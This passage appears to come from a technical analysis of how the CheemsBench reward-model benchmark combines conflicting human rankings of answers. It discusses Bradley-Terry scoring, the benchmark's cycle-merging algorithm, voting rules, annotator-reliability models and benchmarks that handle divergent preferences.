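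Suppose three people each judge one of the three pairs, and their choices follow Bradley-Terry with the same scores. The probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or 6.4%. The cycle in the other direction is equally likely, so the total probability of a cycle is about 13%. A cycle in CheemsBench therefore does not prove that the annotators had different underlying preferences.

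Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared two ways of learning scores from rankings of K answers. One fits the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings. The other splits each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model, as OpenAI did. They proved that both methods approach the true scores as the amount of data grows, and that with enough data the whole-ranking method gives more precise estimates, which simulations supported.

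These proofs don't show how many answers people should rank at once. Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of using the same rankings, but a team planning a benchmark has to choose which judgements to collect. The model Zhu and colleagues used also assumes that a person ranks nine answers as reliably as three. They acknowledged that people have trouble comparing many things, so they kept K, the number of answers compared, small. They also cited advice to ask for preferences over no more than seven options, a limit that OpenAI's largest sets exceeded.

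### Best-worst scaling

Researchers can also collect a partial ranking with best-worst scaling, which *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) credits to the choice researcher Jordan Louviere. Annotators usually see four items and pick only the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A ranks above the other three, and B and C rank above D. These two choices order five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

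An item's score is the share of its sets in which annotators chose it as best minus the share in which they chose it as worst. An item that appears in eight sets and is chosen as best in five and worst in one scores (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. According to *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021), about 2N sets of four give reliable scores for N items. For 100 items, that means about 200 sets, compared with 4,950 possible pairs.

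*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compares the two methods for annotating how positive or negative words and phrases are. With the same total number of annotations, best-worst scaling gave significantly more reliable results. The difference was largest at about five annotations per item or fewer, which is typical of language research.

With three answers, picking the best and the worst gives the complete ranking, so a CheemsBench triple without ties is a best-worst task of the smallest useful size. With five answers, the same two choices would settle seven of the ten pairs and leave the middle three answers unordered. That might be enough for a benchmark concerned with best-of-N sampling, where the top answer matters most. But best-worst choices save a lot of work only when there are many items, and five answers make only ten pairs. Kiritchenko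 and Mohammad's result for words also may not hold for answers of several hundred characters, which take much longer to read.

The finding about rating scales is relevant to CheemsBench because its annotators score answers from 0 to 5 before comparing them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that experts making aesthetic judgements used a five-point scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Individual annotators' rankings were closer to the consensus with pairwise comparison (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than with ratings (0.71 to 0.87).

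CheemsBench avoids part of this problem because its final ranking uses only the order within each triple. A strict annotator who scores three answers 3, 2 and 1 and a lenient one who scores them 5, 4 and 3 produce the same order. Scoring habits can still matter when two answers get the same score, since some people use the scale more coarsely than others. In the aesthetic comparisons, annotators' tie rates ranged from zero to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

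### Time and consistency in other experiments

Most measurements of annotation time come from short items. *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022) reports that a task with four phrases takes about 30 seconds, so one pass through 326 tasks, enough to rank 60 phrases, takes two and a half to three hours. Contrary to its hypothesis, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparisons were not significantly faster than ratings among eight participants, who had to read about twice as much text when comparing. Reading probably takes up a larger share of the time for long answers.

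In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), comparing every pair took longer than giving star ratings, but participants clearly preferred the resulting ranking.

Another way to save time is to choose each pair based on earlier answers, as a sorting algorithm does. *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022) applied this to 50 medical images. Sorting took 206 to 211 comparisons, while comparing every pair took 1,225. The expert annotator spent longer on each comparison when sorting (3.17 seconds instead of 1.23), probably because sorting skips many easy pairs, but finished in 10.6 minutes instead of 25.1.

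Sorting saves fewer comparisons with five responses than with longer lists, since it takes at most seven comparisons instead of the ten needed to compare every pair. It saves them by skipping any pair whose order follows from earlier judgments. If an annotator has put A above B and B above C, the program assumes that A is above C. An annotator who would have preferred C to A can't record that preference, so the finished ranking looks consistent even though the annotator's preferences are not.

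## Turning conflicting judgements into one ranking

The five ranked triples for a CheemsBench prompt contain 15 judgements on ten pairs of answers, and some of those judgements contradict one another. Wen and colleagues wrote an algorithm that combines them into one ranking. Where judgements conflict, it gives the answers involved the same place instead of counting votes. As a result, no pair left in the benchmark contradicts any annotator's judgement of it. But about three pairs in ten end up tied, and one odd triple can remove every pair from a prompt.

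### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm works on a preference graph, in which each answer is a point and an arrow runs from the preferred answer in each pair to the other.

1. Split each ranked triple into its three pairs. If the annotator preferred A to B, draw an arrow from A to B. If the annotator called them equal, draw two arrows, one in each direction.
2. Look for a cycle with a depth-first search. Start at any answer, follow an arrow to the next one, and keep going as far as possible, backing up at each dead end to try another arrow. If the path returns to an answer already on it, it has closed a cycle.
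3. Merge the answers in the cycle into a single node. Any arrow between one of them and an outside answer becomes an arrow between the new node and that outside answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no cycle is left.
5. Take every node that no arrow points to and put them all in first place. Remove them along with their arrows, put the nodes that nothing now beats in second place, and so on. Answers inside a merged node share its place.

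Step 5 is a topological sort. Step 3 of the published pseudocode mistakenly leaves the merged node with an arrow to itself. The search would find that arrow as a new cycle every time and never stop, so a working program has to delete it.

The two arrows for a tie form a cycle, so the algorithm treats ties and contradictions alike. Two answers end up tied if one annotator calls them equal and another prefers one of them, or if the two annotators prefer different answers.

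Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four triples on answers 1 to 5: 1 > 2 = 3, 3 > 2 > 4, 1 > 5 > 4 and 1 > 2 > 5. Their final ranking is 1 > 2 = 3 > 4 = 5. The triples shown explain the tie between 2 and 3 but not the one between 4 and 5, since the only annotator shown comparing 4 and 5 preferred 5. The remaining triple, on answers 3, 4 and 5, must have ranked 3 first and 4 tied with or above 5.

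### A cycle of three answers

Suppose five annotators rank the triples of answers A to E as follows:

| Answers in the task | Ranking |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C > A > B |
| B, C, D | C > B > D |
| C, D, E | C > D > E |
| D, E, A | D > A > E |
| E, A, B | A > B > E |

Five of the ten pairs appear in two tasks, and the two annotators agree on all five. The judgements still conflict, because A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A. No single annotator created this cycle, since no task contained all three answers.

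A search that starts at A finds the cycle A → B → D → A. The algorithm merges A, B and D into one node, X. Every annotator who compared C with one of these three preferred C, so the arrows from C now run to X. Every annotator who compared E with one of them ranked E lower, so the arrows to E now start from X. The three remaining arrows (C → X, X → E and C → E) contain no cycle.

Nothing beats C, so it comes first. With C removed, nothing beats X, so X comes second and E comes last. The final ranking is C > A = B = D > E. Of the ten pairs, the three inside X are now ties and the other seven go into the benchmark. This ranking is sensible because everyone agrees on the best and worst answers, and the judgements give no way to order the three in the middle.

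### What the ranking guarantees

In graph theory, a strongly connected component is a largest possible group of points in which a path of arrows leads from each point to every other. In the example, A, B and D form one component, and C and E are each a component of their own. The algorithm finds these components and puts them in order. Merging a cycle doesn't create or remove any path between answers, so the ranking is the same whichever cycle the search finds first, and Wen and colleagues are right to call it unique. A method that Robert Tarjan published in 1972 finds all the components in one pass.

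The algorithm never reverses a judgement. If an annotator preferred A to B, the arrow from A to B stays in the graph unless A and B merge, and while it is there, step 5 cannot remove B before A. So A ends up either above B or level with it. If a pair survives, everyone who compared the two answers preferred the same one, and no chain of other judgements points the other way.

If annotators judged every pair, the result is a full ranking with ties, because any two components have at least one arrow between them and all those arrows point the same way. If they didn't, the two components would have merged. The ring of five triples covers all ten pairs, so every complete set of CheemsBench judgements gives such a ranking.

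When some judgements are missing, the ranking can still order pairs that nobody compared. Suppose the only judgements are A over B, B over C and A over D. Nothing beats A, so it comes first. With A removed, nothing beats B or D, so they share second place and C comes third, giving A > B = D > C.

Nobody compared A with C either, but the judgements A over B and B over C suggest that order. No judgement connects D with C. D ranks above C only because C has more answers above it, but a benchmark that split this ranking into pairs would treat "D is better than C" as a human preference.

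This could affect the human-labelled part of the CheemsPreference training set, which used the same protocol. Its prompts have 5.07 answers on average, so some must have more than five. A ring of six triples over six answers covers only 12 of the 15 pairs, missing the three pairs on opposite sides of the ring. Wen and colleagues do not explain how they divided lists of more than five answers into tasks.

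Once annotators have compared every pair, extra judgements can never increase the number of usable pairs, because each one either repeats an existing arrow or adds one that causes a merger. Suppose nine people in ten would prefer A to B. With one annotator, the chance of a judgement against A is 10%. With ten, the chance of at least one is 65%, and one is enough to tie the two answers. More judgements therefore tend to produce more ties, whereas in most statistical methods more data gives a sharper result.

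### One triple that ties all five answers

The second example has four annotators whose rankings all fit the order A, B, C, D, E, and one whose ranking does not:

| Answers in the task | Ranking |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A > B > C |
| B, C, D | B > C > D |
| C, D, E | C > D > E |
| E, A, B | A > B > E |
| D, E, A | D > E > A |

The annotator for D, E and A put A last. That adds an arrow from E to A, completing the cycle A → B → C → D → E → A through all five answers. The algorithm merges them into one node, and the final ranking is A = B = C = D = E. The prompt yields no preference pair, so it does not affect a reward model's accuracy.

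Only two of the 15 judgements, D over A and E over A, conflict with the order that the other four annotators followed. The annotator who made them may be right. For example, answer A might contain an invented fact that only this person checked, which would make A the worst of the five.

Either way, only A's position is uncertain. All nine judgements that compare B, C, D and E with one another fit the order B > C > D > E. The six pairs they cover were sound, but the algorithm discarded them along with the four that involve A.

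A single contrary judgement is enough to merge all five. If the annotator had ranked A between D and E, or above both, the five would not all have merged. But one arrow from E to A completes the long cycle, and so would a tie between A and E, since a tie adds an arrow in each direction. Annotators who often declare ties therefore have a good deal of influence over the ranking.

When all the other judgements follow one order, the damage depends on how far apart in that order the two answers are:

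| Places between the two answers | Answers tied | Pairs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours in quality) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 (best and worst) | 5 | 10 |

The first row applies only if another annotator judged the same pair the other way. If nobody did, the mistake goes unnoticed and no pair is lost.

The algorithm discards at most one pair when someone confuses two nearly equal answers, which is the kind of mistake people are most likely to make. If someone puts the worst answer above the best, which looks most like a slip, it discards all ten pairs.

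Suppose an annotator accidentally enters one triple backwards, with the worst answer first, and every other judgement fits the true order. The answers' numbering is unrelated to their quality, so the triple is equally likely to contain any three of the five. Seven of the ten pairs survive if the three answers are neighbours in the true order, which is the case for three of the ten possible triples. Four pairs survive for another four triples, and none survive for the remaining three, so an average of 3.7 pairs survive.

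If annotators entered 2% of triples backwards, almost one prompt in ten would contain a reversed triple. The team's reviewers would presumably catch some of these, especially since a reversed ranking should clash with the annotator's own scores.

### Whether tied answers are about equally good

Wen and colleagues merge the answers in a cycle because they take them to "exhibit comparable quality". This is reasonable for short cycles. With one judge per pair, the Bradley-Terry model gives a 25% chance of a cycle among three equal answers, 13% for answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and less than 3% for scores of 4, 2 and 0. A cycle is about nine times as likely among equal answers as among widely spaced ones, so it is fair evidence that the answers are close.

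The premise is weaker for long cycles. In the example with the odd triple, every judgement that bears on B and E supports the same order, so nothing suggests that they are close. They are tied only because one judgement about A completed a cycle that includes them both. The answers come from models of very different strength, so a prompt on which all five merge could easily have one excellent answer and one useless one.

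Ties cause a different problem, because small differences add up. One annotator may see no difference between A and B, and another may see none between B and D, while a third compares A with D and finds A better. All three can be right if the differences between A and B and between B and D are too small to notice. The two ties connect A, B and D in both directions, so the algorithm merges them and drops the third annotator's preference, even though A and D differ the most.

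The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that annotators make mistakes mainly when answers are close in quality. But they can misread a label or enter a ranking backwards with any answers, and these mistakes cause the ties between answers of very different quality.

The team could test the premise with the annotators' scores from 0 to 5, which the algorithm ignores. If the answers in merged groups usually scored within a point of each other, that would be good support for the premise. A group containing both a 5 and a 1 would suggest a mistake or a serious disagreement that someone should recheck. Wen and colleagues do not report this comparison.

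There is still a good argument for merging when building a test set. A wrong label penalises every reward model that judges the pair correctly, while a missing label only makes the benchmark smaller. Merging cautiously deletes doubtful pairs, and CheemsBench is large enough to lose some. However, the deleted pairs are not a random sample. They come mostly from prompts on which people disagreed, so the benchmark mainly tests preferences that its annotators shared.

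### Conflict ratios for people and for GPT-4o

Wen and colleagues measure disagreement with a conflict ratio, which compares the original judgements with the final ranking. They also had GPT-4o label both halves of the benchmark, and they report the ratio for each set of labels:

| Who judged | Open Prompt | Human Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.200 | 0.216 |
| GPT-4o | 0.259 | 0.317 |

They conclude that GPT-4o is less consistent than people, and that the Human Instruction prompts may be harder to judge.

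The ratio is described in words, without a formula. It most naturally means the share of individual judgements that the final ranking does not reproduce. The algorithm never reverses a judgement and always keeps a tie as a tie, so on this reading every conflict is a preference that the algorithm turned into a tie. With 15 judgements per prompt, a ratio of 0.2 means that about three preferences became ties.

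The conflict ratio is the share of judgements the algorithm erases, not the share that are wrong. In the example with the small cycle, the algorithm erases four of the 15 judgements (A over B twice, B over D, and D over A), so the ratio is 0.27. In the example with the odd triple, the ratio is 1.0, although 13 of the 15 judgements fit a single order. If a fifth of the prompts were like the second example and the rest had no conflicts, the overall ratio would be 0.2, but fewer than 3% of judgements would be out of line.

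The gap between people and GPT-4o also depends on how each worked. GPT-4o very probably compared every pair separately when it labelled the copies of the benchmark, as it did for the training data. Wen and colleagues do not describe this step, but the judging prompt they print has room for only two answers, and their chart of position bias shows only two positions for GPT-4o.

Ranking should lower the human ratio, because one person's ranking of three answers cannot form a cycle the way separate verdicts can. But half the pairs get a second human judgement that can contradict the first, which should raise the human ratio relative to GPT-4o's, since GPT-4o presumably judged each pair once.

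Random guessing is an extreme case that shows which effect is stronger there. Ten separate verdicts without ties have 1,024 possible outcomes, of which 544 tie all five answers, 240 tie four, 120 tie three, and 120 give a complete order. Guessing would therefore give an average conflict ratio of 0.71. The human format, with five triples ranked at random, would give 0.81, so it produces more conflict under random guessing.

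The same is true when mistakes are rare, because most of them then involve two answers of nearly equal quality, where only a second judgement reveals the mistake. The difference in format therefore probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's higher ratio, and it may even make GPT-4o look better than it is.

The annotators' discussions and the later reviews favour the human side of the comparison, since GPT-4o's verdicts apparently went into the calculation uncorrected. If the human corrections came before the team calculated the ratio, the human figures are based on corrected judgements. People are probably more consistent than GPT-4o on these prompts, especially the Human Instruction ones, where the gap is ten points. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain if neither side's judgements had been corrected.

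The difference between the two human figures is much smaller, at 1.6 points, and could be due to chance. One merger erases several judgements, so the ratio probably varies a lot from prompt to prompt. If its standard deviation across prompts were 0.3, the difference would be about 1.3 standard errors.

### How many pairs survive

Excluding ties, CheemsBench has 7,838 comparisons for the 1,146 prompts in the Open Prompt subset and 9,762 for the 1,346 prompts in the Human Instruction subset. These average 6.8 and 7.3 pairs per prompt, out of a possible ten. Across both subsets, 17,600 of 24,920 possible pairs remain, or 71%.

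This assumes that the published figures count pairs in the final rankings. If they count the annotators' original judgements instead, more than half of the 15 judgements per prompt would have to be ties, which seems unlikely. The figures for the training set are harder to interpret. Its human-labelled part has 11.5 comparisons per prompt, more than the ten pairs that five answers form. Either some of its prompts have many more answers than the average, or the team counted repeated judgements for this part.

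The Human Instruction subset has a higher conflict ratio than the Open Prompt subset but keeps more of its pairs, which makes sense if its annotators declared fewer ties. About 32% of Open Prompt pairs end up tied. If the conflict ratio of 0.20 accounts for 20 of those percentage points, annotators declared the remaining 12 or so themselves. In the Human Instruction subset, about 27% of pairs end up tied and conflicts would account for 22 points, which leaves only about 6.

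This calculation is rough because the conflict ratio counts pairs with two judgements twice, but the result is plausible. Many public prompts have a single correct answer, and two models that both find it may well deserve a tie. The result also offers another reason for the higher conflict ratio on user prompts. When an annotator calls two answers equal, there is no preference for the algorithm to erase, so a group with fewer ties has more preferences that can conflict.

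The average conceals how the surviving pairs are spread over prompts. Five answers can leave only certain numbers of pairs:

| Ties in the final ranking | Surviving pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One group of two | 9 |
| Two groups of two | 8 |
| One group of three | 7 |
| A group of three and a group of two | 6 |
| One group of four | 4 |
| All five | 0 |

An average of seven pairs per prompt could mean that almost every prompt has one group of three tied answers, or that 70% of prompts have a complete order and the other 30% have no pairs. In the second case, the accuracy figure would be based on only about 1,740 of the benchmark's 2,492 prompts. Wen and colleagues do not publish the distribution, but anyone with the finished rankings could calculate it.

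## Other ways to combine judgements that disagree

When one triple conflicts with the others and ties all five answers to a CheemsBench prompt, the merging algorithm discards all ten pairs. Voting rules and statistical models would keep most of them, but they sometimes label a pair differently from the only person who compared it. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether people disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things from an answer.

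### Voting rules and the odd triple

In the earlier example, four annotators' rankings fit the order A, B, C, D, E, and the fifth annotator ranked D above E and E above A. For eight of the ten pairs, every annotator who compared the pair agreed with the order A to E. The two annotators who compared A with E disagreed, and the only one who compared A with D preferred D.

Majority vote labels each pair with the answer that more of its judges preferred, and records a split vote as a tie. Here A and E tie, and the other nine pairs have a winner. But A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so the cycle remains and no ranking fits. A benchmark could use the nine pairs without a ranking, but a discriminative reward model could get at most eight of them right, because scores cannot form a cycle. Merging the cycle after the vote gives A = B = C = D > E and keeps four pairs. Majority vote achieves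 little on CheemsBench because each pair has at most two judgements, so no judge can be outvoted.

Win counting gives an answer one point for each judgement it wins. Each answer appears in six judgements, and the totals are A 4, B 4, C 3, D 3 and E 1. The ranking is A = B > C = D > E, which keeps the eight pairs that are not tied. It ties A with B although both judges who compared them preferred A, and it places A above D although the only judge who compared them preferred D.

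Copeland's method counts contests instead of judgements, giving an answer one point for each rival it beats by majority vote and half a point for each tie. B scores 3, A 2.5, C and D 2 each, and E 0.5. Both ways of counting wins are reasonable, but B holds first place alone under Copeland's method and shares it when judgements are counted.

Of all possible orders of the answers, 120 for five answers without ties, the Kemeny rule picks the one that contradicts the fewest judgements. The order A, B, C, D, E contradicts only two of the 15, D over A and E over A. No order does better, because any order contradicts one of the two judgements on A and E, and breaking the cycle contradicts at least one more. Two people support each of the links A over B, B over C and C over D, but only one supports D over A. The best order is unique because reversing D over A is the only way to break the cycle while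 contradicting only one judgement.

The Kemeny rule does not always give a single best order. In the smaller example, where A beat B, B beat D and D beat A, the orders C, D, A, B, E and C, A, B, D, E each contradict one judgement. Both put A above B. Keeping only the pairs that the best orders rank the same way would leave eight pairs, one more than merging does.

The Kemeny rule picks the order most likely to be true if all judgements have the same chance of being wrong, below one half, and the mistakes are independent. Neither condition is realistic here. The two judgements against A came from one person's ranking and probably share a cause. The four judgements in A's favour came from only two people, so the vote on A is two to one when counted by person.

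The dissenter could also be right about A. The table gives the number of wrong labels under each rule if A is really the best answer and if it is the worst, assuming B, C, D and E are in the right order.

| Rule | Final ranking | Pairs kept | Wrong if A is best | Wrong if A is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | All tied | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote, then merging | A = B = C = D > E | 4 | 0 | 1 |
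| Win counting | A = B > C = D > E | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Copeland's method | B > A > C = D > E | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Kemeny rule | A > B > C > D > E | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Leaving A out | B > C > D > E | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a simple compromise. A is the only answer whose removal leaves no cycle, so a program could drop it and keep the other four. For a test set, six safe pairs are probably better than ten that include four doubtful ones. This works only when removing one answer resolves the whole conflict. If A matters, someone has to read it again, which happens in adjudication by discussion but can't happen under a voting rule.

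### Fitting scores to the judgements

The Bradley-Terry model, which developers use to train reward models, can also rank the answers to a single prompt. A program finds the five scores that make the 15 judgements most probable. For the odd triple, they are about 0.8 for B, 0.6 for A, 0.1 for C, −0.2 for D and −1.4 for E. Like Copeland's method, the model puts B first, although both people who compared A with B preferred A. A and B each won four of their six judgements, but A was compared with E, the weakest answer, twice and B only once.

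These scores are very uncertain. The gap between B and A is 0.14, with a standard error of about 1.1. Even the gap between B and E, the highest and lowest, is 2.1 with a standard error of 1.4, so it could plausibly be zero. The real uncertainty is larger, because these standard errors treat the judgements as independent, and the three from one triple are not. Reducing the standard error on the gap between B and A to 0.5 would take around 70 judgements per prompt.

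The plain model would not produce usable scores on most prompts. If an answer wins every comparison, raising its score always makes the data more probable, so its best score is infinite. L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that finite scores exist only when a path of wins leads from each answer to every other. The merging algorithm ties all five answers under the same condition, so on a complete set of CheemsBench judgements the plain model gives finite scores only for the prompts that merging discards.

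Researchers deal with this by adding information. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes adding a fictitious item that wins once and loses once against every real item. With five answers and 15 real judgements, this adds ten invented judgements, which would strongly influence the scores. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which introduces a clinician-annotated dataset on mental healthcare, notes that a simple Bradley-Terry model for each question risks overfitting. It instead estimates something about each annotator from all the questions they answered.

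The Bradley-Terry model also needs an extension to handle ties. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a corpus whose makers ranked arguments with a tie-adjusted version. Only one crowdworker judged each pair in that corpus, so agreement on the comparisons can't be measured. A fitted model can produce a precise-looking ranking even from judgements that no second annotator has checked.

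### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining labels from people who make different kinds of mistakes. Each annotator has a table of error rates, which shows how likely they are to give each label for each possible true label. The method starts with rough labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates the error rates from those labels, then uses the rates to reweigh the votes, and repeats these two steps until the labels stop changing.

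This works without any known right answers because the annotators' accuracies can be worked out from how often they agree with one another. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 82% of the pairs they share, and each agrees with annotator 3 on 58%. If their mistakes are independent and all three do better than guessing, only one set of accuracies fits: 90% for the first two and 60% for the third. When annotator 1 then prefers A and annotator 3 prefers B, the merging algorithm would record a tie, but the odds are 6 to 1 that A is better, if both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand.

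Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, applied a similar idea to comparisons. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives annotator k a reliability η_k between 0 and 1:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \eta_k\,P(A \succ B) + (1-\eta_k)\,P(B \succ A)$$

P(A ≻ B) is the Bradley-Terry probability. An annotator with η = 1 follows it exactly, one with η = 0.5 is guessing, and one with η = 0 consistently reverses it. If A's score is 2 points above D's, A has an 88% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model. An annotator with η = 0.95 would still prefer D in 16% of cases, and one with η = 0.6 in 42%. Because the less reliable annotator is more likely to prefer D anyway, their vote for D lowers A's score less.

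*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* reports, based on Chen and colleagues' experiments, that the plain Bradley-Terry model does badly when workers vary in reliability. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several later models that give more influence to more precise annotators, and *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds a Bayesian version that estimates each rater's quality.

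One prompt has only fifteen judgements, and each annotator probably ranks a single triple, which is far too little data to estimate reliability. CheemsBench as a whole has enough. Its 29 annotators ranked 12,460 triples, or about 430 each. Someone else also judged two of the three pairs in each triple, so each annotator has about 860 judgements to compare with a colleague's, enough to estimate an overall agreement rate to within a few percentage points. That single rate might not describe an annotator who is good at mathematics and poor at classical poetry. Reliability would also probably vary less among trained professionals than among anonymous crowdworkers, so Wen and colleagues might gain little from estimating it.

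The more serious objection is that these models measure reliability by agreement. If one annotator checks facts and the others rarely do, the careful one will disagree with the rest and get a lower weight. The same happens to someone who understands the answers but prefers a different style.

### Error or a real difference of opinion

Merging, voting and adjudication all assume that the answers have a true order and that disagreement obscures it, which is reasonable for a sum or a historical date. But readers can also disagree without making mistakes, and their majority preferences can even form a cycle. Suppose three readers rank three answers, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. More careful annotation would not remove the cycle, because none of the readers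 has made a mistake.

The main evidence that such differences are common comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual votes behind two English datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone declared a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

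They then classified the causes of the disagreement. A pair can have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
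| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors explain a minority of the disagreements in both datasets. When someone asks whether gold or silver is the better gift, one reader wants 350 words of considerations and another wants 50. Neither is mistaken, but a ranking that puts the short answer first is wrong for the reader who wants the long one.

These figures depend on categories that Zhang and colleagues developed from 100 examples per dataset. When three of them labelled 50 more from each, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of about 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They inferred the causes of disagreement by examining the pairs, so they may have attributed a disagreement to length when one annotator was careless. They also excluded pairs with only slight preferences, which removed many of the close calls where inconsistency is most likely. Wang and colleagues found that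 disagreement in the same two datasets often forms distinct clusters of opinion instead of small variations around an average. This fits Zhang and colleagues' account, but it is not independent evidence because the data are the same.

Some evidence suggests that people can also disagree because of error or because they have no firm preference. In the repeated comparisons described earlier, people contradicted their own choice about a third of the time after three days, so some of the disagreement between people must come from individuals being inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labels range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to responses with no preference behind them. It recommends settling which of these a label is before deciding how to combine it with others. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied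 majority labels at the boundary between hateful and offensive posts, and hypothesizes that reward models may also silence minority views. It concedes that a two-to-one split could mean that one person misread the post.

Wen and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' paper as a reason to design their method to "reduce preference-induced noise", although Zhang and colleagues had argued that most disagreement is not noise. Like discussion between annotators, the design suits questions with a checkable answer better than poems or advice. When annotators disagree about a poem, the merging algorithm has one advantage over the voting rules, because it calls the answers equal instead of declaring the majority right. But this gives two answers that strongly divide readers the same label as two that everyone finds equally good. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), earlier work had left open the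 general question of what an aggregated preference measures when several answers to a prompt are acceptable.

### Benchmarks with several valid preferences

Newer benchmarks avoid the problem by specifying whose preference counts. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) has 1,097 English items in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, each with four responses. The responses vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, each on five levels, and any two differ clearly in style. A language model then wrote a prompt for each response that made it the only suitable one. For a question about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition is paired with a terse, formal response, and a request for something to tell teenagers at a safety workshop is paired with a casual, wordy one.

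Every response is therefore right for one prompt and wrong for three others, so a reward model that always prefers the same style will fail. Zhou and Li tested 24 models. The best model chose the better of two responses 70.0% of the time and the best of four 49.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of each prompt. The model with the highest accuracy on pairs, a discriminative one, ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a generative model almost as accurate, did so in 16%.

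*RMGAP* shows that reward models often miss a preference even when the prompt makes it plain. It cannot show how they should treat a prompt like the one about gold and silver, where the user has not said how much detail they want. Language models wrote the responses and the tailored prompts, and people checked a random 20%, so the labels do not record any actual reader's preference.

*Personalized RewardBench* focuses on what individual users want. Its 2,830 questions come from a dataset that records what each asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to meet those wishes and another to avoid them. Human annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5. In the arts section, the two kinds of answer averaged 4.94 and 4.55 for factuality, but 4.84 and 1.46 for meeting the asker's wishes.

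Gemini-3-Flash had the best accuracy, 75.9% on the lifestyle section, possibly helped by judging its own writing. The reward models in this main test did not see the user's history, so they could only guess what the user wanted. Accuracies around 70% suggest that most people share many of these wishes. General quality may also have helped, since the preferred answers were slightly better overall. In the society section, they scored 4.97 for helpfulness, against 4.30 for the other answers. Adding the raw history to the input made the reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to first turn the history into a list of likely wishes generally recovered the loss, and often raised accuracy above the level without history.

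The paper bases its claim that its scores faithfully predict results in practice on six reward models. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With six models, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual test.

### Dropping contested pairs or keeping the vote

A benchmark without information about users can leave out items that people disagree about. *Omni-Reward* (2025), whose prompts may include images, video or audio, had three annotators label each item. It discarded 23% for invalid criteria and then 15% for conflicting preferences, and kept 3,725. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which covers long research reports, had three annotators with PhDs rank the reports for each task and discuss any differences. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%, and the team discarded cases that remained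 unresolved, since each report might have its own advantages.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks for language models, so that the benchmarks don't penalise a defensible policy such as refusing or asking for clarification. They trained a reward model to predict which prompts divide people and applied it to WildBench, which uses an LLM judge. Among the 50 prompts rated most divisive, 21 had one answer that complied and one that refused, and the judge preferred the compliant answer every time. In another six cases, a model asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the judge preferred the other answer in five.

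As with merging, the drawback is that the benchmark covers only the preferences people share. If it requires unanimity, it also shrinks as a team adds annotators.

Keeping the vote shares as labels avoids this. If three of four people prefer A, the label is 0.75, and the benchmark compares it with the probability p that the reward model gives A:

$$\text{penalty} = -0.75\ln p - 0.25\ln(1-p)$$

The penalty is lowest, at 0.56, when p is 0.75. A reward model that is 95% sure of A gets 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 for one that gives A and B equal probability. Accuracy would count the overconfident model as fully correct. The method suits discriminative reward models trained with Bradley-Terry, whose scores convert to probabilities. A generative model that answers only A or B would have to give several verdicts or state a probability.

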